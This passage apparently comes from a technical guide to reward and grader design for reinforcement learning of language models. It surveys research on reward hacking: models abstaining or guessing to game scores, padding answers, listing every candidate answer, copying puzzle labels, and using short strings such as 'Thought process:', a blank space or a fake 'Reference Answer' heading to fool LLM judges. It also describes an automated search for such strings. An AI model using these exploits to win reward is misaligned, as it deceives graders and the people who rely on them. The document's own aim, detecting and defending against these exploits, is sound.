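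Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses an LLM judge with a ten-point scale. The judge's instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations, so a confident made-up answer may still score higher than "I don't know".

Whether a metric penalizes wrong answers more than abstentions can change which model looks better. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered 76.8% incorrectly, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini, which usually abstained.

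Those are evaluation results, but in *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same scoring as a reward to train two models with GRPO on NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions. The reward improved accuracy in both models but eliminated abstentions. Qwen2.5-7B had abstained on 32.5% of questions before training and abstained on none afterwards. Its correct answers rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, and its wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0%. Llama-3.1-8B had rarely abstained before training, and its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7%.

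### A penalty for wrong answers

The classic remedy is to deduct points for errors. The designer chooses a confidence threshold t, then gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being correct earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper lists this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3, which is the figure in the 2026 paper.)

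Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly. If it answers everything, it averages 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, while the refusal probe gets 0. That looks like a serious flaw in the reward, but the 40% is an average. Perhaps the model is right 85% of the time on 40 familiar questions and 10% of the time on 60 obscure ones. The average scores are then:

| Policy | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) |
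|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer only the familiar questions | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

With either penalty, the best policy is to answer the familiar questions and abstain on the rest. This is the right incentive for calibrated answering, because a model scores highest by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeds t. Always abstaining scores higher than answering everything, which is appropriate if errors are as bad as the penalties imply.

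The refusal probe's raw score also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Kalai and colleagues show that giving 1 for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer creates the same incentives as giving 0 for abstaining and penalizing wrong answers. If t is 0.75, the probe scores 0.75 instead of 0.

Strong models can also score below the refusal probe. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with the scoring rule stated in the prompt. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

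### How training collapses into "I don't know"

A penalty for wrong answers can define the right goal and still be hard for a model to learn from. Gao and colleagues trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, and the models often ended up abstaining on every question.

They trace this to groups that contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers. If seven of eight attempts are wrong and one is "I don't know", GRPO gives the abstention the same advantage (2.65) that a lone correct answer would get, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 3. A weak model produces many of these groups early in training. Abstaining may well be right on those questions, but the update also makes it more likely on questions the model could have learned to answer.

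After training with this reward, Qwen2.5-7B, the weaker of the two models, abstained on 83.0% of NaturalQuestions and answered only 11.9% correctly, about half its original rate. Llama-3.1-8B abstained on 53.6%, and its correct answers fell less, from 38.7% to 34.9%.

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show that a model can stop answering questions even when it still knows the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of attempting an answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

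In a control run with the reward signal removed from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. The reward signal on the hard questions had therefore caused the model to abstain on the easy ones. Someone watching the average reward would have seen it rise from a negative value towards zero, which looks like progress.

Recovery is slow because a model that never answers can't discover that answering pays. Let a be the probability that the model attempts a question and m the average reward for an attempt. The gradient that changes a is proportional to

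a(1 − a) × m

The first part is 0.25 when a is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when a is 0.001. The usual penalty for drifting from the reference model shrinks by the same factor, so it doesn't pull the model back either. In one run with a 7B model, a stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps before the model began answering again.

GRPO can also change the threshold. If seven of eight attempts abstain, the one answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Training then favors answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. With t set at 0.75, the model is meant to abstain on questions it gets right 60% of the time, but in this situation GRPO trains it to answer them.

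Training does not always collapse into refusal. Che and colleagues tested a forced choice between answering and refusing at the first token, not refusals in free text. They also note that earlier projects used a penalty of 1 without runaway refusal, perhaps because their training questions were easier for the model. This is easy to check before training by scoring the untrained model with the planned penalty. If its average score is below zero, the refusal probe scores higher and collapse is a real risk.

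### Rewards designed to prevent the collapse

*TIAR* (2026) varies the reward for abstaining with the difficulty of the question, measured by how often the model's attempts are correct. Gao and colleagues use a simpler rule, giving abstentions +1 if no attempt in the group is correct and otherwise −1, the same as wrong answers. They first train with this rule on part of the data and with the plain 1-or-0 reward on the rest, so that the model improves its answers before it learns when to abstain.

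Whether this works better depends on the cost of an error. The last two columns below apply two penalties to their published results for Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions, in points per 100 questions:

| Training reward | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| 1 if correct, otherwise 0 | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
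| 1, 0 or −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 | −7.4 |

KARL has the best score with a penalty of 1, but it scores below the refusal probe with a penalty of 3. One reason may be that a single lucky answer in a group makes abstaining as bad as being wrong. If a model is right 10% of the time, 57% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one correct answer.

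Che and colleagues take abstention out of training altogether. The model answers every question, and a small added component reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. With Y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

2Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

After training, the system withholds any answer whose confidence is below t. In the 1.5B model, the share of questions whose answers met this threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

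This reward needs a different probe that gives a nonsensical answer and reports zero confidence. The probe earns 1, while a correct answer with full confidence earns 3. Without the 2Y term, which adds 2 for a correct answer, both would earn 1, and an honest attempt with a 40% chance of being right would average 0.76. Training would then favour deliberate nonsense on hard questions.

### Pairing the refusal with a guess

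A zero for the refusal probe is reassuring if the worry is over-refusal, but it is also what a grader that encourages guessing would give. The designer therefore needs a guessing probe as well, which answers every question however poor its chances. It could give the most common answer in the dataset or a quick guess from the untrained model. The two probes are most informative on tasks where the designer already knows whether to answer:

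| Task | Should score higher | Should score lower | If the order is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Refusal | Harmful help | Training encourages harm |
| Harmless request | Ordinary helpful answer | Refusal | Training encourages over-refusal |
| Question that nobody could answer from the prompt | "I don't know" | Guess | Training encourages invention |
| Question the model usually gets right | The model's answer | "I don't know" | Training encourages abstention |

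The third row requires "I don't know" to earn more than a wrong guess. If both earn zero, occasional lucky guesses give guessing a higher average reward than abstaining. Unanswerable questions, like the airline requests that call for no action, have to stay in the training set for the model to learn when to abstain.

Another probe combines a guess with an abstention: "It's probably Paris, but I don't know." If the grader looks for the correct answer first and then for an abstention, this reply scores 1 when Paris is right and 0 when it is wrong, so it always avoids the penalty for a wrong answer. Adding "but I don't know" to every guess would then make guessing worthwhile even below the chosen confidence threshold.

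## Very long outputs and outputs that list every answer

A reply can also list every possible answer as a hedge. If a grader only checks whether "Paris" appears in the text, a list of the world's capitals gets full marks.

The maximal-length probe can score well because the grader accepts a list of answers that includes the right one, because the grader gives longer text higher scores, or because the output is too big or complicated for the grader to handle. Each problem needs a different repair. A designer can tell them apart by testing three outputs separately: a list of candidate answers, an ordinary answer with filler added, and a huge or convoluted output with no answer in it.

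### The padded copy

Learned reward models are well known to favor longer outputs. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues found that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement from training on human preferences. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* still ranks verbosity as the most common form of reward hacking.

LLM judges have a similar bias toward long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois and colleagues, 2024) corrects for it by estimating what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the other model's. This makes a leaderboard fairer, but it adjusts an average over many prompts, so a longer attempt can still score higher within a GRPO group.

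To test whether the grader rewards length, the designer takes an answer, adds filler that contributes nothing, and scores both versions. The padded version should not score higher.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) ran a version of this test on five reward models, using grade-school math questions. Each question had a correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer (184 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). An older reward model did no better than chance at telling the two shorter answers apart, but it usually preferred the correct answer when it was the wordier version. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

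It helps to pad the wrong answer too. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer and 0.01 points per word:

| Answer | Original length | Padded to 477 words |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.71 | 6.77 |
| Wrong | 1.84 | 4.77 |

This reward model scores the padded wrong answer above the short correct one. If only the correct answer were padded, the model would seem to become more accurate.

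Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the reward models. They averaged a model's internal activations over wordy correct answers and over concise ones, and took the difference as a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from the activation h before the model computed its score:

h − (p · h)p

This narrowed the gap in both kinds of model without making them less accurate.

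Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, can favour longer steps even when the logic is the same. When testing these models, a designer therefore has to pad individual steps as well as whole solutions. *CoLD* (2025) subtracts an amount proportional to a step's length from its score. It also trains a small module to estimate how much of the score comes from redundant phrasing, which a word count can miss.

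The improvement from training often doesn't require the extra length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard GRPO with a learned reward doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. When the researchers rescaled the rewards to discourage needless length, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score still rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

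Answers can also get longer when the grader has no length bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, traces one such case to how the training code averaged its loss. If the code averages over all the tokens in a batch, a long output counts for more than a short one with the same reward. The guide recommends averaging within each output first, with a hard limit on length as a backstop.

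### Rubrics that add points for each item

A rubric is a list of criteria that an LLM judge checks one by one, and the reward is usually the weighted share that the answer meets. In RubricHub, a popular training set, 90.2% of the criteria require something to be present and only 8.6% require something to be absent, so extra text can gain points but seldom loses any. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, while length had almost no relationship with meeting those that require something to be absent.

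Generic filler may not reveal this problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) edited an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Merely paraphrasing an answer changed it by about 1 point, which gives an idea of the judge's noise. The other edits had these effects under three ways of combining the criteria:

| Edit | Criteria added up | Criteria grouped, each group all-or-nothing | Rewritten groups with failure conditions |
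|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

When rubric points are summed as usual, an answer can drop its most important advice, mention one more relevant item and score higher. Padding that only repeats the topic would not have revealed this, so a probe for a rubric should add a list of specific names, such as conditions and medicines.

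Training with the summed rubric made answers four times as long, and their score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Halving the length limit shortened the answers by 42% but raised that score only to 27.1. With the rewritten groups, the score was 36.8, well below the untrained model's. Points are still added across groups, so adding material still raises the reward.

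Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, make padding costly instead. Their reward combines R, the usual share of criteria met, with P, the share of the answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct:

reward = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose an output has ten sentences, all useful, that together meet half the criteria. P is 1, R is 0.5 and the reward is 0.67. Adding ten more sentences, two of them useful, raises R to 0.6 but lowers P to 0.6, so the reward falls to 0.60. The usual reward would have risen from 0.5 to 0.6.

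In the medical experiment, training with the usual reward increased the average answer from 2,432 to 9,195 characters, and a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's only 3.1% of the time. Adding two criteria to the rubric, one of which forbade padding, barely helped (8,457 characters and 4.3%). With the combined reward, answers averaged 3,533 characters and won 68.0% of comparisons. The weak point is judging which sentences are necessary, because the training grader's verdicts on this correlated at only 0.53 with those of stronger models.

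### Lists that contain the right answer

Zhu and colleagues report that the agent that printed τ-bench's whole database passed only one more airline task out of 50 than the do-nothing agent, and about four more retail tasks out of 115, for a retail score of 9.6%. A required string can be as short as "4", which a large dump of data is almost certain to contain. Subtracting the do-nothing agent's result on each task shows how much printing the database adds.

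Tests of a mathematics checker should include two outputs that list several final answers, one with the correct answer first and the other with it last. If the checker accepts both, the model can pass by listing guesses until one is correct. The reference checker in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reads only the last boxed answer, which limits the model to one guess.

Partial-credit metrics are harder to protect. Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *MaskSearch*, trained search agents with a reward for recall, the share of the reference answer's tokens that appear in the model's answer. The model raised its recall by adding irrelevant text, so they tried a length penalty:

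reward = recall − 0.2 × min(max(log₂(L / 8R), 0), 4)

Here L is the length of the model's answer and R is the length of the reference. The penalty is zero until the answer is eight times as long as the reference, which leaves room for eight candidates of the same length. The model learned to list candidates within that limit. The penalty also never exceeds 0.8, so a list that contains the answer earns at least 0.2 however long it is, while a short answer with no matching words earns 0. A probe that listed every name in the search results would have exposed both problems. Wu and colleagues got better results from an LLM judge that marked each answer right or wrong.

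*ZeroSearch* (2025) reports that a search model trained with an exact-match reward gave excessively long answers to increase its chance of including the right one. A strict exact match would reject such answers, so the actual check may have been looser. The researchers switched to F1, which also accounts for how much of the answer is correct.

F1 reduces the reward for listing but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model has narrowed a question down to k equally likely candidates, all the same length and with no words in common. One guess earns 1/k on average, and listing all of them earns 2/(k + 1):

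| Candidates | Guess one | List all, scored by F1 | List all, scored by recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1 |

Listing every answer always has the higher average. This may help explain why, in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), a model trained on F1 gave answers about 18% longer than one trained on exact match. The exact-match model scored higher on both exact match and F1.

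A short answer can also cover every possibility. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) reports that during pilot training, a model answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10", and some LLM graders accepted it. Tests of an LLM grader should therefore include a short description that fits every possible answer.

### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the trains' cars and labels every train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker applies the rule to the same trains and compares the results with the labels, so it also accepts a list of the eastbound trains, which the model can copy from the puzzle.

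Their isomorphic test checks the same output again after renaming every train and car. Colours and other properties stay the same, so a real rule still works, but a list refers to trains that no longer exist. If train0 has a red car called car0, the results are:

| Output | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| A train is eastbound if it has a red car | Pass | Pass |
| train0 is eastbound | Pass | Fail |
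| A train is eastbound if it has car0 | Pass | Fail |

The last output is a list disguised as a rule, and Helff and colleagues found GPT-5 producing a longer version of it.

GPT-5 Nano found real rules for only 3% of the 250 hardest puzzles but passed another 74% by listing labels. With the ordinary checker alone, its measured success rate would have been about 77%. GPT-5 Mini passed 59 of these puzzles by listing labels at its highest reasoning setting and none at its lowest.

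Models that Helff and colleagues believe were not trained with RLVR never used the trick. This suggests that RLVR leads models to use it but doesn't prove it, because they could only presume how OpenAI had trained its models, and two Olmo models trained with RLVR didn't use the trick either. Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7B Olmo model, one with the ordinary checker and one with the isomorphic test. For the copy trained with the ordinary checker, the rewards under the two checks began to separate around step 250, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. For the copy trained with the isomorphic test, the gap stayed near zero.

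A short script that copied the labels from each puzzle would have exposed the flaw before training. Renaming doesn't catch every kind of list, because an output that identified each eastbound train by a full description of its cars instead of by name would still pass. Testing the rule on trains that the model has not seen would catch many of these lists.

### Outputs that reach a limit

Training runs usually cap output length. An output that reaches the cap often has no final answer, so the grader rejects it even if the reasoning was sound. According to Gupta and Joshi, penalising these outputs adds noise to the reward, while leaving them out of the update helps only when the cap is short. Leaving them out has the same drawback as dropping timeouts.

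*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks for a smartphone assistant, counts a run as a failure if it overflows the model's context window. It also stops a run after 200 steps or when its time runs out.

A designer can test these limits by adding filler to a reference solution until it is just under the cap, and then until it is just over. The shorter version should get the same score as the original unless the reward deliberately penalises length, and the record for the longer one should show that it was cut off. Filler with no answer should score zero at both lengths, not produce a missing score. If the judge receives only the beginning of each output, the designer should also test an output that has a correct answer at the start and a contradictory one at the end.

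### Code that overwhelmed a judge

Gaia2's verifier checks each state-changing action against a reference action. It requires exact matches for details such as email IDs and uses an LLM judge for free text. In Gaia2's search tasks, the verifier checks only the final message to the user. When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier as a reward, the model learned to fill these messages with increasingly complex code, and the judge accepted them.

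In one example, the user asked which contact appeared most often in their calendar. The model wrote that it would give the result, but then produced tangled template code with nested conditions and named no one. Adding a general check on message style stopped this.

A static length probe would probably have missed the problem. The published message is only about a paragraph long, so its complexity seems to have mattered more than its length. A probe made of template code might have worked, but someone would have had to think of it. Froger and colleagues tested their verifier with altered copies of correct actions, and they acknowledge that such tests catch only behaviour the designer anticipated. The verifier matched human labels on 98% of 450 recorded runs, but those runs came from various models being run on the benchmark, so they are weak evidence of what a model would do after training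 against the verifier.

Training can reinforce an exploit only if the model sometimes produces it and the reward function sometimes accepts it. In 12 of Lyu and colleagues' main GRPO runs, the model learned to exploit an LLM judge. Each time, the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest product of the rate at which the starting model produced it and the rate at which the judge accepted it. A simpler version of the Gaia2 code had probably appeared by chance and passed at least occasionally.

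Someone reading the untrained model's accepted messages might have spotted it, but only if it was fairly common. If it appeared once in 10,000 outputs, a sample of 1,000 would have had only about a 10% chance of including it. A training run can produce tens of thousands of outputs, and it reinforces each lucky success. For this kind of fault, a short trial run in which someone reads the highest-scoring outputs is probably more useful than a longer list of probes.

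## Short phrases that fool LLM judges and reward models

Some LLM judges accept a two-word reply that contains no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run went wrong. They were training a 7B model on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge saw each question, the model's reply and the reference answer, and gave a reward if it decided the reply matched the reference. During the run, the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

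On 5,000 new questions, 94.26% of the trained model's replies were only "Thought Process:". Another 3% were "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these empty openings correct. Real attempts would earn more reward on average only if the judge accepted more than 90% of them.

### Ten phrases and the judges that accept them

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten replies of this kind, which they call master keys. Four are a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others are "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each reply to a range of judges as the answer to about 18,000 questions from five datasets, three of mathematics (GSM8K, MATH and past papers from the AIME competition) and two of general questions. None of the replies answers a question,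 so every acceptance is a false positive.

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate | Where the highest rate occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | Blank space, AIME |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | "Solution", AIME |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | "Thought process:", general questions |
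| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | "Solution", MATH |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | Blank space, MATH |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | "Thought process:", AIME |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | "Let's solve this problem step by step.", GSM8K |

Omni-Judge and General-Verifier are trained specifically to check answers. General-Verifier has one of the lower average acceptance rates, but it accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of the AIME questions, compared with 0.1% for "Solution". The designer should therefore check each phrase and dataset separately.

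### Why a judge accepts a colon

These mistakes are odd because the judge has the reference answer in its prompt and only has to compare the reply with it. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the question themselves and then compare their own solution, instead of the reply, with the reference. They had noticed Claude 4 doing this occasionally.

Removing the question from the judge's prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, which gives this idea some support. But on NaturalReasoning, a general dataset, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is incomplete. A judge is also most likely to need to see the question when it is a general one, to tell whether two differently worded answers agree.

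Letting the judge reason before its verdict and taking the majority of five verdicts had mixed effects. This combination cut Qwen2.5-72B's rate on one general dataset from 51.4% to 5.3% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%. A vote among different judges may also help less than it seems. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which nine frontier judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes because they tended to make the same mistakes.

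Even small changes to the judge's instructions may affect how often it accepts these phrases. Lyu and colleagues left out the question and told their judges to reject nonsensical answers. With that prompt, Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of mathematics problems. Zhao also tested the model without the question, and it accepted the same phrase on 12.1% of MATH problems. The problems were not identical, but the wording of the prompt is a more likely cause of such a large gap. A published rate is therefore a poor guide to how the same judge will behave with a different prompt.

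### Training the judge on truncated answers

To fix this flaw, Zhao and colleagues trained a judge to reject solution openings as answers. They took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. A typical one is a statement that to solve the problem we need to find the mode, the median and the average. They labelled these sentences as wrong, added them to 160,000 ordinary judging examples, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. None of the ten test phrases appeared among the new examples.

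The resulting judge, Master-RM-7B, accepted the ten phrases 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst. It still agreed with human graders on ordinary answers about as well as GPT-4o did.

However, much of this improvement came from the ordinary examples. An earlier judge with the same base model, trained on only the original 160,000 examples, already averaged 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B. The truncated answers mainly removed the remaining high rates, such as about 11% for a few phrases on NaturalReasoning.

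In a later test, new strings fooled the two judges almost equally often. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) used automated search to find a large collection of strings. At least one string fooled the earlier judge on 10.8% of MATH problems and Master-RM on 9.6%. Training on truncated answers had taught Master-RM to reject openings, but these strings took other forms.

### A constant reply at the top of a leaderboard

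In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran an unrestricted search for a string that fools LLM judges, and built a "null model" that sends the same reply to every prompt. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares each reply with another model's answer, the null model had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. The length correction did not prevent this because the reply was not winning by being long.

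The researchers designed this reply to confuse the judge about the structure of its prompt, then improved it with an automated search. A plain constant such as "0" would probably not have revealed the flaw, as with BLEURT's hotel review.

A model in training is also very unlikely to write such an elaborate reply by chance, so the null model is weaker evidence about what training would reinforce. It is still a serious problem for a public leaderboard, where someone may cheat on purpose. The plain constant string "Thought process:" is much more dangerous as a reward bug because many models already write it.

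### Searching for strings that a model would write

Li and colleagues limited their search to strings that a language model is likely to produce. Their judges answer "Yes" or "No", and the search uses the numerical scores, z, that the judge gives to those two words before it picks one:

F = z(No) − z(Yes)

The judge accepts a reply when F is below zero. For each judge and dataset, the search works as follows:

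1. Take 50 questions. After each one, add a heading that introduces a solution and let the judge model predict what comes next.
2. Keep the 300 likeliest single tokens, then the 200 likeliest two-token continuations, and so on down to five continuations of seven tokens.
3. Put each of these roughly 690 strings into the judge's full prompt in place of a reply, and keep the ones that make F negative.
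4. Rank them by the number of questions on which they work.

For a 7B judge, the search takes 30 to 40 minutes on one A100 GPU and needs no starting list of phrases. It found fragments of formatting, special markers that normally start the assistant's turn in a chat, and openings such as "Okay."

In 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, at least one of the strings fooled the judge on more than 90% of questions. That is a demanding test for a judge, because each question counts as a failure if any string in the collection works. The figures for Llama-3.3-70B on MATH show how much the size of the collection matters:

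| Strings tried on each question | Questions on which at least one works |
|---|---|
| The best one | 32.7% |
| The best 10 | 61.5% |
| The best 70 | 71.0% |
| All 936 | 99.85% |

The top row is more informative for reinforcement learning than the bottom one, because a model can easily settle on one string but would struggle to learn which of 936 works on each question. Some single strings were much stronger. "Okay," alone fooled Qwen3-30B on 85% of MATH problems and 87% of GSM8K problems.

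The strings were less effective when Li and colleagues added them to the end of a wrong solution. At least one string still fooled Omni-Judge on 58.1% of questions and Llama-3.2-3B on 27.5%, but the figure was no more than 23% for the judges based on Qwen and Gemma. A designer should test the strings both alone and after a wrong solution, since a model may keep its wrong solution and learn to add a string.

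The search can miss triggers if it draws its candidates from the wrong model. When Li and colleagues drew candidates from Omni-Judge, they got 526 strings that the judge accepted, but 491 of these contained a correct answer to one of the test questions. The other 35 each worked on only one question. Strings drawn from general-purpose models were far more effective against the same judge. For a training run, the natural source of candidates is the model the designer is about to train.

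### Runs that ended in empty replies

To see whether a model would find such triggers without help, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on 500 MATH problems, using Qwen3-30B as the judge. They called a run collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong outputs out of the run's 8,000 (2.5%). Five of ten runs collapsed on MATH and three of ten on GSM8K.

Of the 13,190 wrong outputs that the judge accepted in these 20 runs, 88% were empty. The runs varied widely, and one GSM8K run accounted for 5,629 of the 13,190.

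The judge must have been prone to accepting empty replies on at least some problems before training, because training did not change the judge. Li and colleagues do not give the rate. The nearest figure is 82.9%, the share of MATH problems on which at least one of Zhao's ten phrases fooled this judge. A blank space is one of the ten, but the figure does not show which phrases worked.

The training runs give a rough estimate of how often the judge accepts empty replies. In one MATH run, the model was sending empty replies by step 170 of 500. At 16 outputs a step, it would have sent about 5,300 more outputs, and the judge accepted 200 empty replies in the whole run. If nearly all the later outputs were empty, the judge accepted about 4% of them. The same calculation gives at least 50% for the worst GSM8K run. Part of the difference may come from what counts as empty, since a judge can treat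 no characters, a space and a line break differently. Testing all three would be sensible.

Even at a 4% false positive rate, sending an empty reply to all 500 problems before training would have produced about 20 false positives, which should have been enough reason to stop and investigate.

The reward may not explain the whole collapse. A rate of 4% is well below the 15.4% of outputs that were actually correct across the MATH runs, so in that run empty replies probably earned less reward on average than attempts to solve the problem. Two of ten MATH runs with a repaired judge also ended in very short replies, although that judge rarely rewarded them. Unstable training probably caused some of the shortening.

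A larger model did better. In three runs with a 7B model, the judge accepted 96, 164 and 191 wrong outputs, and about 85% of the outputs it rewarded were correct.

### A verifier that passed the test and failed in training

Li and colleagues also used General-Verifier as the reward. All five runs collapsed, and about half of the outputs in each run were false positives. When a solution was cut off before its answer, the verifier generated an answer in its own reasoning and then marked it correct.

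Yet this verifier had accepted almost none of the short strings in their test on the three mathematics datasets. That result is hard to reconcile with Zhao's, in which General-Verifier accepted a blank space on 66.8% of MATH problems. The two studies' results also differ for Omni-Judge, which accepted a blank space on 49.4% of MATH problems in Zhao's test but almost none of the ten phrases in Li's.

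The way Li's search reads the verdict may explain this. It looks at the judge's first word, which is fine for a judge that replies only "Yes" or "No", but General-Verifier and Omni-Judge normally write some text before their verdict. If this is the explanation, it is another reason to run probes through the code that training will use.

Truncated solutions are also worth testing separately. A designer can cut the reference solution just before its final answer and check that the judge rejects what is left.

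### Hardening a judge, and the triggers that survive

Li and colleagues used the strings they had found to retrain each judge on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers in casual wording, which the judge should accept. The rest were bare trigger strings, ordinary wrong answers, and triggers inside sentences that looked like part of a solution.

Before this training, strings found on Llama and Gemma models fooled Qwen3-30B on 98.3% of questions. Afterwards they fooled it on 0.4%. Its training had used only strings found on Qwen models, so it seems to have learned something more general than a list of forbidden strings. When the retrained judge served as the reward in GRPO, none of the 20 runs collapsed. Average false positives on MATH fell from 655 to 42 per run, and accepted empty replies across all runs fell from 11,594 to 74.

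With Omni-Judge, the choice of training strings made a huge difference. Li and colleagues sorted its 265 strings into nine types, such as chat markers, imitation headings and short pieces of formatting, and tried several selections:

| Strings used in training | Questions on which a string from another model family works |
|---|---|
| None | 30.4% |
| The 10 most effective | 98.2% |
| 10, covering all nine types | 4.0% |
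| 50, mostly from two types | 99.9% |
| All 265, with every type equally frequent | 10.0% |

Two of the repairs made the judge much worse on unseen strings, even though it rejected almost all the strings it was trained on. Each row comes from a single training run, and these figures may share the problem with reading Omni-Judge's verdict. Still, the result is a good reason to keep some triggers out of the repair and test the judge on them afterwards. A version trained on only five strings also wrongly rejected 16.5% of correct answers.

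A second search, with a different random seed, found 3,954 new strings. For 10.3% of questions overall and 19% of GSM8K questions, at least one of these strings fooled the hardened Qwen3-30B. Searching the hardened judge's own likely outputs produced 807 candidates, none of which fooled it, so a designer who ran only that search would have wrongly concluded that the judge was fixed.

In the same check on a hardened 7B judge, 18 of 685 attempts succeeded. Fifteen of them contained a second "Reference Answer" heading followed by a wrong number, and the judge compared the reply with that false reference. Code can strip such headings from a reply before the judge sees it. Of the other three, one was correct, one nearly copied the right polynomial but had the wrong first coefficient, and one was a multiple-choice letter in lower case.

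Filtering the replies helps some judges far more than others. When Li and colleagues discarded every string that contained a special marker, a heading or a word such as "answer" or "yes", the success rate against the original Omni-Judge fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. The rate against the original Qwen3-30B fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary text fooled that judge too.

### Scoring every one-token reply

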